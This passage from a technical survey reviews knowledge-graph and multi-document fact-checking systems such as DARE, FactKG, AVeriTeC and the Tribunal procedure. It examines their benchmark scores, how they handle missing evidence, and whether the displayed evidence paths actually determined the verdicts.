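ExFaKT could connect a claim to the graph only if a person or a mining program had supplied a suitable rule. Many newer systems use a language model instead of rules. They find the claim's entities in the graph, collect the triples around them, have the model select the relevant ones, and repeat the search from any new entities in those triples. This works on ordinary sentences and on relations that no rule covers. But it weakens the link between the trace and the verdict, because the model may have relied on something other than the displayed facts.

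### From FactKG to DARE

*FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset that has become a common test for such systems. It contains about 108,000 English claims to check against DBpedia, roughly two thirds of them in a colloquial style. A claim may need a single triple, join several facts, need a chain of triples through an intermediate entity, or assert only that an entity has a certain relation. Some claims are negated. Each claim is labelled supported or refuted and comes with a list of its DBpedia entities, so a system tested on FactKG does not have to work out which of several people with the same name a claim is about.

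In *FactGenius* (2024), a language model filters the DBpedia links around the listed entities. In *ClaimPKG* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025), a small specialised model first guesses the triples that would settle the claim, and this "pseudo-subgraph" guides the search for real ones. In other systems, a language model writes a short program that runs on the graph. The program fails if it uses a relation name that isn't in the graph.

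Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, avoid this problem by fetching triples first and choosing among them afterwards. Their system, published in September 2026, uses one model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, in three roles: retriever, reasoner and controller. For every entity *e* in the claim, the retriever looks up all the triples that contain it:

Γ<sub>e</sub> = {(*h*, *r*, *o*) in the graph : *h* = *e* or *o* = *e*}.

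The model then ranks these triples by relevance to the claim and keeps the top *k*. In the next round, the search also covers the entities in those *k* triples, so it reaches facts two or more links away.

Some filtering is unavoidable, since highly connected concepts in one medical graph have about 33,000 direct neighbours on average (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *LogosKG*). But filtering leaves the reader with only the few triples the model chose. The ones it passed over could include a fact that conflicts with the claim.

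The reasoner writes one argument that the evidence supports the claim and another that the evidence refutes it, and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The paper describes the two assessments as independent, although the prompt it prints asks for both scores in one response. The controller keeps the highest score that each side has reached in any round, *C*<sup>+</sup> and *C*<sup>−</sup>, and computes the gap

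Δ = |*C*<sup>+</sup> − *C*<sup>−</sup>|.

If the gap is at least 0.5, the model reads the best argument on each side and gives a verdict. Otherwise the search goes on, for up to five rounds.

One of the paper's examples is the claim that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where French is one of the languages. In the first round, the retriever finds (Aaron Boogaard, placeOfBirth, Canada). The supporting side scores 0.55 and the refuting side 0.45, so the search continues. The retriever then moves from Canada to (Canada, language, French language), the scores change to 0.95 and 0.10, and the verdict is "supported".

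Li and colleagues give the final gap as 0.85, which uses only the second-round scores. By their own formula, the earlier 0.45 still counts, so the gap is 0.50 and only just reaches the threshold. Under this rule the highest scores never fall, so a mistaken high score in the first round stays in the calculation whatever the search finds later.

### How well it works

DARE judged 88.12% of FactKG's 9,041 test claims correctly. The strongest of the program-writing systems, PGR, used the much larger GPT-4o and reached 86.82%.

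| Type of claim | PGR | DARE |
|---|---|---|
| One triple | 93.30 | 94.44 |
| Existence of a relation | 93.10 | 95.23 |
| Chain of triples | 75.96 | 77.28 |
| Several facts joined | 89.95 | 87.58 |
| Negated | 81.16 | 88.89 |
| All | 86.82 | 88.12 |

Negated claims account for most of the lead. On a second dataset, which requires more formal logic, DARE scored 79.26%, compared with 72.50% for the best competing system.

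DARE has the highest FactKG score in its own comparison, but that comparison leaves out *Fact or Fiction?* (Opsahl, 2024), which replaced trained retrieval with simple logical lookups and reported better accuracy with less computation. The researchers also seem to have tuned DARE on the test claims. Accuracy was 80.60% with a limit of three rounds, 88.12% with five and 87.96% with six, and they used the 88.12% as the headline result.

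Removing parts of the system lowered accuracy sharply. It fell to 70.11% with a single round and to 72.21% without the filter. Without the opposing argument, the model called far too many claims supported, so accuracy fell to 63.20%. That is lower than the 65.20% that BERT, an older language model, reached after training on FactKG's claims without evidence. The drop without the opposing argument probably doesn't measure only the value of debate. The stopping rule depends on the gap between the two sides, so removing one side probably disables that rule too.

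### What a missing path means

In the first round of the Boogaard example, the refuting side scored 0.45 because the system had not yet verified the part about French. PGR did worse on the same claim, returning "refuted" after its program failed to run. Both treated a failure to find a fact as evidence against the claim. A system with only two labels cannot mark such a claim as unverified.

This is generally a mistake, because a graph is a partial record. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, distinguish four situations. The graph may support a claim, contradict it (for instance, by giving a different birthplace), or contain nothing reliable either way, which leaves the claim unsupported. The claim may also be out of schema, meaning the graph has no relation that could express it.

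They also prove that better searching cannot remove the difficulty. Two worlds could differ only in whether a certain minor politician studied in Vienna, and the available graph could omit the politician's education. A system would then see the same graph in both worlds. If it accepts or rejects claims using the graph alone, it must give the claim about Vienna the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. No rule based on the graph alone can accept every true claim that the graph omits and also reject every false one.

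Li and Song's alternative is to let the graph shift the model's opinion without overruling it. Each candidate answer gets a weight proportional to

*p* · *e*<sup>−λ*E*</sup>,

where *p* is the probability the model gives it before seeing the evidence, *E* is a cost that is low for a supported answer and high for a contradicted one, and λ sets how much the graph counts. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to an answer the graph does not support (cost 1) and 0.2 to one it does (cost 0). With λ = 1, the unsupported answer still wins, with a probability of 0.60. With λ = 2, it drops to 0.35. This is a theoretical proposal without experiments, but it exposes a conflict between coverage and explanation. Allowing for gaps in the graph means letting the model's memory settle some cases, and in those cases a displayed path cannot fully explain the verdict.

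*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) criticises FactKG and ClaimPKG for assuming that the evidence must be in the graph. A new claim may concern something too recent or too obscure for the graph to cover. Some newer datasets allow for missing evidence. *ClaimDB* (2026) pairs 53,368 claims with databases and labels 45% of them "not enough info". About half of those claims cannot be expressed in the database.

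### Adding text from the web

Gong and colleagues' system searches the web when the graph doesn't have enough evidence. GPT-4o first searches Wikidata, then chooses whether to extend that search by one link, search the web or give a verdict. It filters the web pages for relevance, turns the remaining sentences into triples or notes on existing entities, and adds these to the graph evidence, but treats them as less reliable than what came from the graph.

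They tested the parts on FEVER; HOVER, whose claims may need up to four Wikipedia articles; and LIAR-New and AVeriTeC, which contain real-world claims. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and refuted claims.

| Evidence | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o alone) | 55.3 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| Graph | 72.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
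| Web | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Graph and web, fixed steps | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Graph and web, model chooses | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

The model did better with web evidence alone than with graph evidence alone on all four datasets. On HOVER, it did worse with the graph alone than with no evidence. Perhaps it rejected claims when the graph lacked information about them, though the paper doesn't investigate this. The graph contributed most on FEVER. On AVeriTeC, adding graph evidence to web evidence with fixed steps made results worse.

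The paper's main comparison gives the full system higher scores on two of the datasets, 72.8 on HOVER and 81.3 on LIAR-New, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. FIRE, a competing system that uses only text, scored 72.8 on LIAR-New, so it did better than the full system on that dataset if the full system's correct score is 70.8.

Missing graph facts remained a problem. In about three quarters of the errors on HOVER and AVeriTeC, and 83% of those on LIAR-New, the graph was insufficient and the model had requested a web search. On FEVER, though, 65% of the errors came from the model giving a verdict straight after the first graph search. The evaluation also kept part of the assumption that Gong and colleagues criticise. It excluded claims without verifiable evidence and sorted the rest into two labels, so the system could not score better by recognising that it lacked enough evidence.

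Another response is to build a graph from text already at hand. GraphCheck (2025) extracts one from long documents and passes the graph to a language model. ClaimVer (2024) also aims to make the evidence visible by attributing the claims in a text to triples in a knowledge graph. A constructed graph may not help when the model can read the text. On three datasets that supply the evidence, Gong and colleagues measured an average of 66.4 for GraphCheck and 73.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no graph.

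As with ShallKnow, added facts make a trace harder to check. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) therefore scores whether an added link is correct separately from whether a source passage entails it. Some systems have the model write the missing triples itself. *From Storage to Access* (2026) specially trains models to add triples alongside a retrieved subgraph, and an AI judge found that over 80% of the added triples did not follow from the subgraph. The researchers aim to draw out what the models have stored, and they attribute these triples to that memory, but a reader could easily mistake them for retrieved evidence.

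### A true path that decided nothing

Even if every triple comes from the graph, the model may have based its verdict on something else. DARE prompts the model to judge the claim using both the retrieved facts and "your own internal knowledge", and to rely on the latter if the facts are irrelevant, which is sensible when the graph has gaps.

One claim, adapted from an example in Li and Song, is that the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series in 2014. The search returns (Lou Seal, mascotOf, San Francisco Giants) and (San Francisco Giants, lastChampionship, 2014 World Series). Both triples are true, and together they are enough to verify the claim. But, as in the *Interstellar* example, the model's weights may already link Lou Seal with 2014 strongly enough to produce "supported" from the claim alone, and the displayed triples would be the same whether or not the model relied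 on them.

Changing the triples would expose the difference:

| Triples given to the model | Verdict if the path decides | Verdict if memory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Both, unchanged | supported | supported |
| Championship changed to 2012 | refuted | supported |
| Championship triple removed | not enough evidence | supported |

In ordinary use, a reader sees only the first row. Changing a triple is a better test than removing one because it makes the path conflict with the model's memory. When a triple is missing, a system with two labels has no correct response. If the verdict stays the same after a removal, this shows only that the model could reach it without the path, not that it ignored the path when it was there.

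### Experiments that alter the graph

Li and colleagues did not report such a test on DARE, or a run of Qwen3-8B on FactKG without the graph, so it is unclear how much of the 88.12% depends on the retrieved triples. The most informative recent experiment tested question answering instead of claim verification. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions with 50 Wikidata triples each. He then replaced all the triples for each question with the triples for a different question. One prompt told the models to use only the provided facts, and the other also let them use their own knowledge. He scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

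| Triples | Only provided facts | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| For the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

The graph mattered a great deal on average, but much less for questions the models could already answer without it. When given the wrong triples and allowed to use their own knowledge, models scored 0.551 on those questions and 0.006 on the others. If this carries over to claim verification, the verdict is more likely to have depended on the path when the subject is obscure than when it is famous.

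The strict prompt nearly eliminated answers from memory, so it seems a good choice for systems that display a path. Canedo could not measure how much accuracy it loses, if any, when the right triples are present, because the two prompts produced differently formatted answers and the scoring program handled one format better. The top row of the table therefore does not show that the strict prompt is worse.

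In a separate test, Canedo kept the triples needed for the answer and replaced all the others with unrelated material. Accuracy rose by only 0.003. The share of cited triples that matched a supplied triple fell from 0.914 to 0.888, so about one citation in twelve had no match even before the replacement. He calls this measure "faithfulness", but a model could score perfectly on it by citing supplied triples that it never used.

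The swap is also a limited test of what decides an answer, because it removed the correct facts and added irrelevant ones at the same time, and it never supplied a plausible but false alternative, such as the 2012 championship. Canedo cites an earlier attack of that general kind on RoG, a system that reasons along graph paths. Adversarial triples cut RoG's F-score from 70% to 38%, so that system, at least, drew on the graph.

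Older experiments on models for commonsense questions found much less dependence on the graph. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) showed that a graph's meaning and structure could be changed drastically without hurting the models' performance. People did not find explanations drawn from either the original or the altered graphs very plausible. In *SalKG* (2021), shuffling all the relation labels in the graph reduced one method's performance by less than 1% in some settings. This is not surprising, because that method could answer without using the graph, but a path displayed beside its answers would have been little evidence of what it relied on.

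*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* used sentences as evidence instead of triples. It removed the sentences a model had cited and asked the model for a verdict again. Models often kept their verdict and cited another sentence, or none.

However, *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports that a language model did far worse from memory than with a graph, even after 40% of the triples critical to each question had been deleted from the graph. Memory alone therefore can't account for the success of such systems. But the comparison covers whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether the path decided a particular answer. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) also warns that the usual question sets overlap with what models have memorised, which can inflate the scores of graph-based systems.

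A simpler check is whether the displayed evidence is enough to reproduce the finding. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 21 findings produced from financial data by fixed queries, with no language model in the reasoning. For two of them, the explanation left out the trading volumes on which the finding depended. The check catches incomplete evidence, but the Lou Seal path would pass it.

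### Measuring what each entity contributes

In *Ex-GraphRAG*, Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) tried to make it possible to inspect how information from the graph reaches the language model. They worked with systems that give the model a subgraph both as text and as a vector computed by a graph neural network. Standard graph neural networks repeatedly mix each entity's information with that of its neighbours, so nobody can see directly how much a given entity contributed.

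Their replacement adds up separate contributions instead. The share of entity *j* is

*f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) · Σ<sub>i</sub> ρ(1 / (1 + *d*<sub>ji</sub>)) / *n*<sub>ji</sub>,

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is a numerical representation of the entity, *f* and ρ are functions the network learns, *d*<sub>ji</sub> is the number of links between *j* and *i*, and *n*<sub>ji</sub> is the number of entities at that same distance from *i*. The shares add up exactly to the network's combined output, before any final transformation. They are therefore parts of the calculation itself, unlike attention weights or estimates that another program makes afterwards.

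On biomedical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the system's first answer was correct 28.5% of the time with small subgraphs, against 29.7% for the best standard network. With larger subgraphs, which reach up to three links from the starting entities, the figures were 29.3% and 34.1%. So getting exact shares meant losing some accuracy on harder material.

For a question about tablets or capsules that act on the gene MAPK1, three of about 200 entities, MAPK1 itself and two related genes or proteins, accounted for 60% of the total. But keeping only the 25 entities with the largest shares reduced accuracy over the whole dataset from 28.5% to 25.7% with small subgraphs and from 29.3% to 21.2% with large ones. The researchers conclude that many entities with small shares serve as bridges, such as a drug class that connects a medicine to its target.

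A simpler possibility is that entities contributing almost nothing to the vector still mattered because the language model also read about them in the text. The shares describe only the vector, but the pruning removed entities from the text. Some correct answers may also have fallen outside the top 25.

The shares are also exact only for the graph network's output. That output passes through a further learned transformation before the language model combines it with the text and its own memory. A developer can use the shares to see whether the graph network favoured irrelevant entities, but not whether the favoured ones led to the answer. Kor Sade and colleagues examined only one question in detail and did not test whether the shares help people check answers.

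## Gathering and linking evidence from several documents

Systems that look for evidence in articles, reports and web pages instead of a knowledge graph must themselves find the links between facts. In the *Interstellar* example, one sentence identified the director and another gave his date of birth, and neither settled the claim alone.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use an example with one more link, the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives Alder as Mira's birthplace, and a third places Alder in France. A search using the claim's words could easily miss the third passage, which shares only "France" with the claim. But a system that has already found Mira's birthplace can search for Alder by name. This is the main argument for retrieving evidence in several steps.

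*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) turned such claims into a standard test based on Wikipedia. It contains 26,171 claims adapted from question-and-answer pairs, according to *ClaimPKG*. Researchers call each step in the chain a hop. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (2024) reports that the validation set has 1,126 claims with two hops, 1,835 with three and 1,039 with four. Most of the longer claims run over several sentences, so a system also has to work out what a word like "he" refers to. Jiang and colleagues found that an existing model did much worse as the number of hops increased.

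HoVer has only two labels, supported and not supported, so a false claim gets the same label as one that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Its claims are also artificial, whereas someone who checks a real claim doesn't know in advance how many documents they will need or whether the right ones exist.

### Searching in steps

A system that searches repeatedly needs a way to choose the next query and a rule for when to stop. Pavlíček and colleagues built simple versions of the main designs:

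| Design | How it chooses the next search | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The model reads the passages found so far and names a missing fact | The model reports that it has enough, or three rounds have passed |
| Question ledger | The model writes up to three questions in advance, then a follow-up for each one still open | No question is open, or the follow-ups are done |
| Dependency controller | The model plans up to four steps and puts each answer into the next query | The plan is complete, or a step fails |
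| Tool agent | The model picks its own searches and passages | It declares itself finished, repeats an action or reaches a limit |

For the Acme claim, the dependency controller would first prompt the model for the name of Acme's founder. The model has to back its answer, Mira, with a quotation, and a program checks that the quotation is in the source. The system moves on to where Mira was born only after this check.

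In *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), the model writes a summary of each article, combines the summaries, and then decides whether to give a verdict or write another query. The user can read all of this as a report on how the system reached its verdict.

More searching can also do harm. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, the model reads at most eight passages before giving its verdict. After each round, the system reselects them by comparing passages with the original claim, so a new passage can displace one that the chain needs. The passage about Alder's location seems especially likely to be displaced because it has so little in common with the claim.

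### AVeriTeC and its score

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators broke each investigation into questions, answered them with evidence from the web, and wrote a justification of how the answers led to the verdict. The four verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Annotators agreed fairly well on the verdict, with a chance-corrected score of 0.619.

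*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of evidence in question-and-answer form. The claim is that Sean Connery refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. The question is whether the letter was genuine, and the answer is that it came from a satirical website. This format suits evidence chains because a later question can build on an earlier answer, and a reader can check each answer separately.

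A program that always returned "refuted" would be right on about 61% of the claims in the development set. Putta and colleagues report that GPT-4o without evidence reached only 53.2% accuracy, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 52.0%. Their system, which used Qwen3-4B with web searches limited to pages published before each claim, reached 76.4%. Evidence clearly mattered here, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a system found the right evidence for a particular claim.

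The AVeriTeC score therefore counts a correct verdict only if the evidence is good enough:

score = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [verdict *i* is correct] · [evidence score *i* ≥ τ],

where *N* is the number of claims, τ is a threshold, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a system gets 70 of 100 verdicts right but has good enough evidence for only 40 of those, it scores 0.40.

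The evidence score compares the evidence a system retrieved with the evidence annotators found. The 2024 shared task, a competition on a common set of claims, used a measure based on shared words, which penalises good answers that are worded differently. In 2025 the organisers switched to a measure from *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024), in which a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the retrieved evidence covers. Akhtar and colleagues found that this measure agreed better with human judgements and was harder to fool.

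The 2025 task allowed only openly available models and one minute per claim. The winner, CTU AIC, scored 0.332. Yoon and colleagues' system came second with 0.271, a third team scored 0.253, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.202. The second-placed system gave correct verdicts for 69.2% of the development set, so weak evidence probably accounts for much of its low score, although its score and its accuracy were measured on different claims.

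A good score still doesn't show that a system used its evidence rather than its memory. The score can also be too low when a system finds a good chain that the annotators missed.

### Claims with images

The 2026 task moved to claims that combine text and an image. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,297 such claims, 352 of them in the test set. A verdict counted if the evidence score was at least 0.3. All six teams beat the baseline score of 0.114. HUMANE won with 0.546, followed by ADA-AGGR with 0.537 and the third-placed team with 0.347.

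The systems did very badly on claims whose evidence was missing or conflicting. About 21 test claims had the label "not enough evidence". The winner scored 0 on these, and the baseline had the highest score, 0.19. Only about seven claims had conflicting evidence, and every team except HUMANE scored 0 on them.

The evidence score was also less reliable than in earlier tests. People rated how well the retrieved evidence covered the annotators' evidence, and their ratings correlated at about 0.5 with each other but only about 0.3 with the automatic score. For evidence from HUMANE, the winning team, the correlation with the automatic score was close to zero. HUMANE submitted only text, and raters often judged the text sufficient even where the annotators had included an image.

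Two teams, which placed first and fifth, generated questions one at a time, using earlier answers to choose later questions. No team ran the same system with and without this step, so Cao and colleagues could not tell whether it had helped.

### Separating search errors from reading errors

Pavlíček and colleagues made that kind of comparison in November 2026, using 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, some of them written to trip up verification systems. A single 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, controlled the searches and gave the verdicts. The researchers saved the passages it read before each verdict to check whether they included the annotators' evidence.

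Every claim was tested with both a small and a full evidence store. The small stores contained only evidence that annotators had selected, so the relevant evidence was easy to find. The full stores contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 and, for AVeriTeC, a large collection of archived web pages for each claim. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, in that order.

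| Search | Small stores | Full stores | Model calls per claim, full stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81 / 74 / 65 | 62 / 57 / 36 | about 1 |
| Gate | 81 / 69 / 65 | 65 / 56 / 34 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Question ledger | 81 / 70 / 64 | 63 / 57 / 37 | 4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67 / 52 / 45 | not tested | not tested |
| Tool agent | 80 / 67 / 65 | 66 / 52 / 42 | 7.7 to 10.9 |

In the small stores, a single search had already found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so a second search could add almost nothing. The dependency controller did worse largely because the small model often failed to produce plans and intermediate answers in the required form.

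The full stores were a fairer test. The single search failed to find complete evidence for 19 of the Wikipedia claims, but the gate and the ledger each recovered it for at most three claims in either dataset. The tool agent searched the most but found complete evidence less often than the single search.

Most differences between the designs were no larger than the noise. Repeating the single search on the full stores changed 32 of the 293 verdicts, although the model received the same request for all but one claim. In a later run with less of this variation, the gate gained between 1 and 4 points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below the single search (95% interval −5.2 to +2.1).

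These results give good reason to doubt that repeated searching helps in general, at least with a small model. They are weaker evidence about claims like the Acme one, because the researchers did not report separate results for claims that need a chain. The 293 claims had also been used to develop the system.

The more surprising result concerned what happened after the search. These are the single search's errors on claims that had evidence:

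| What went wrong | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store, but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the model | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

For AVeriTeC in the full stores, "complete" means only that the model received at least one passage from every page the annotators cited, so a few of those 20 errors may also have occurred because retrieval missed the right passage.

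With the small stores, the most common mistake was returning "not enough evidence" for claims that the evidence settled. This happened for 34 claims, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself did not reach a decision. Four of these claims came from satirical or fabricated news sites, like the one about Connery's letter, but the model did not treat their origin as refuting them.

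In the other 18 cases, the model reached a verdict, but the system's safety rules overrode it. These rules replace a verdict with "not enough evidence" if the model has not linked the verdict to a suitable passage. One rule required an extra check of any claim that reports what someone said. The system applied it to "35% of revenue goes to states", mistaking "states" for a verb. This rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. Altogether, the rules reduced the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65.

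A reader who saw only the final label could not tell whether it came from a cautious model or a faulty rule. The researchers argue that developers should record the verdict before and after applying such rules. A system that explains its verdicts has the same reason to disclose the rules.

In one group of errors, the model's explanation contradicts its verdict. For example, a FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this, marked it as refuting the claim, and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but gave the verdict as "supported" in the same reply. A rule caught the mismatch, but could only change the verdict to "not enough evidence".

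This happened with more than one model. When ten models judged identical evidence, the verdict in 27 replies contradicted every passage assessment that the model had made with confidence. In 19 of those replies, the assessments pointed to the correct verdict. A model's stated reasons can therefore be right when its verdict is wrong, and in such cases the reasons did not determine the verdict.

### Larger models and more roles

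If models often misread evidence they already have, a larger model or a second opinion might help. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested both in a companion study from the same month, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* The models did no searching and instead received each of 300 AVeriTeC claims with its annotators' questions and answers, mixed with some written for other claims.

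The comparison covered single models, a majority vote over five readings by the same model, and a procedure called the Tribunal. In the Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side proposed it. The program derives the verdict from the findings that remain, or abstains if there are none.

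| Method | Correct, of 300 | Decided | Decided verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, all Qwen 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, all Qwen 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% |

The larger models scored lower mainly because they returned "not enough evidence" more often. For example, one claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence confirmed the jail term but referred to the men only as "the pair". The 9B model treated this as sufficient, as the annotators had, while the 27B and Gemma models returned "not enough evidence" because the names were missing.

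It is hard to call that a mistake, because the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim and the larger models arguably followed it more closely. The researchers had also developed their prompts with the 9B model, compressed all the models to fit on one machine, and switched off their extended reasoning. So the result doesn't show that size is useless, and we can infer little from it about the far more capable models now available. But Putta and colleagues found a similar pattern with reasoning switched on. On the same 100 claims, their system was right 75% of the time with a 4B model and 76% with a 32B model.

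Adding roles helped only in combination with the single model. Replacing the 9B model's verdict with the Tribunal's wherever the Tribunal reached one raised the total from 186 to 195. The vote of five did about as well with similar resources, but left no record of quotations. Across all the combinations tested, the Tribunal overturned about 4 or 5 of every 100 correct verdicts.

The auditor largely determined the outcome. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models proposed the quotations. Tribunals with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on 72% to 75%. A Tribunal is therefore close to a second judge with the auditor's tendencies. Choosing an auditor from another developer did not add independence, because the 27B Qwen model and the Gemma model made very similar mistakes.

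The researchers then withheld the right evidence and left only material written for other claims. The 9B model still decided 43 of the 300 claims, the 27B model 21 and the 9B Tribunal 38. Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts were correct. Some of the remaining material may have been relevant by chance, but the models may also have answered from memory.

### How much evidence is enough

A set of evidence is sufficient if it justifies the verdict without further facts. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one item makes it insufficient. For the claim that Acme's founder was born in France, the three passages about Acme, Mira and Alder form a minimal sufficient set. A fourth passage about Acme's products would be relevant but unnecessary, and ten articles about how Mira founded Acme would not be sufficient. A claim can have several minimal sufficient sets, possibly of different sizes.

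An explanation is sufficient if the reader doesn't have to take a missing step on trust, and minimal if nothing in it distracts from the steps that matter. In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) tried to automatically find sets of evidence that were both sufficient and minimal for claims about 195 short videos. Each video came with an average of 28 pieces of evidence, including descriptions of frames, transcribed speech and web search results.

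The method ranks the evidence by relevance and builds a pool of up to ten items. It adds these one at a time, and after each addition prompts a language model to assess whether the evidence is sufficient. It stops when the model outputs "yes" with a confidence of at least 0.8. If the pool runs out before then, the verdict is "insufficient". Otherwise, the method tries removing each item and discards any that isn't needed to keep the evidence sufficient.

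With Claude Sonnet 4, the method selected 4.5 items on average and had an F-score of 0.510, compared with 0.518 when the model was given nearly all the evidence. The difference was well within the margin of error. With Qwen2.5-72B, the method did significantly worse than full evidence because that model accepted too little evidence, selecting only one item in 60% of cases.

Whether a set of evidence counts as sufficient therefore depends on the model that judges it. A model that has memorized the answer might also accept an incomplete chain, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

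They compared the selected evidence with sets that human annotators had marked as sufficient. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets, was 0.882. This is high, but the annotators were the paper's three authors, who knew the correct verdicts. The score also measures agreement with people about which evidence is enough, not whether the model relied on that evidence.

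Letting the system abstain helped, but not enough. It recognised 23 of the 59 claims that the evidence could not settle, compared with 12 when it had to continue to a verdict. But it also returned "insufficient" for 38 of the 136 claims that the evidence did settle. Discarding low-confidence verdicts worked about as well when the model saw all the evidence.

When some evidence is missing, a verdict of "not enough evidence" alone leaves out what the system has found. In the Acme case, a better answer would be that Mira founded the company but the search found no record of her birthplace. The reader would then know which part of the claim is established and what to look for next. Chen and colleagues already ask the model what is missing in the prompt for their sufficiency check, so a system could easily show the answer to the reader.

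### How chains go wrong

The weakest point in a chain is usually the link between two passages. Both may be accurate but concern different people with the same name, or have only a word in common. In the test with withheld evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the 9B Tribunal the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It returned "refuted" based on an answer that identified the source of some other statement as a prank website called React 365. The answer's only connection to the claim was the number 365. The quotation was still genuine, and a fixed rule derived the verdict from it, so the last step was faithful by construction.

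A reader can catch this kind of error by checking for evidence that two passages are about the same thing. This is hard when a passage refers only to "the pair" or "the company", which is one reason to rewrite extracted sentences so that they name their subjects.

Several documents may also repeat a single source. Chen and colleagues list among their successes a claim about a Sydney entrepreneur who used ChatGPT and another AI program to create a cancer drug for his dog. They count three web pages as independent confirmation, but by their own description, one relies on the entrepreneur himself and the other two may repeat his account. The system removed duplicate web addresses, but that doesn't catch two sites carrying the same story. The sign of this failure is a list of sources that agree in every detail and all lead back to one person or report. Chen and colleagues did not measure how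 often it happened.

Missing counter-evidence is harder to notice, because a chain can be complete and correct and still leave out a document that would change the verdict, with nothing in the displayed evidence to reveal the omission. When a false claim is new, no refutation may have been published yet. A large store can add to the problem by supplying plausible material on the subject. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the single search correctly judged 49 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough evidence" with the small stores, but only 14 with the full ones. Nearly all of the errors with the full stores were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", though the researchers did not check whether the extra evidence justified any of them.

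Searching for opposing evidence can help only if the system can then report a conflict. The Tribunal has a role devoted to counter-evidence, and 45 of the 300 claims it judged had the label "conflicting evidence". Yet only two of the 958 verdicts across its six versions reported a conflict.

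## Rewriting evidence sentences so that they can be read alone

A sentence often loses part of its meaning when a system takes it out of an article and puts it in a list of evidence. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, give an example from a Wikipedia article on Croatia at the football World Cup: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". On its own, this could be about any team in any competition. The rest of the paragraph supplies most of what is missing, and a rewriter can add it in stages:

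| Version | What the addition does |
|---|---|
| Croatia's best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final. | Names the team, but not the competition |
| Croatia's best result thus far in the World Cup was reaching the 2018 final. | Names the competition, which is enough for most readers |
| As of 2018, Croatia's best World Cup result was reaching that year's final. | Dates "thus far", but only by inference, since the paragraph lists tournaments up to 2018 without giving its own date |
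| As of 2018, Croatia's best World Cup result was reaching that year's final in Moscow. | Adds a true fact that is not in the paragraph |

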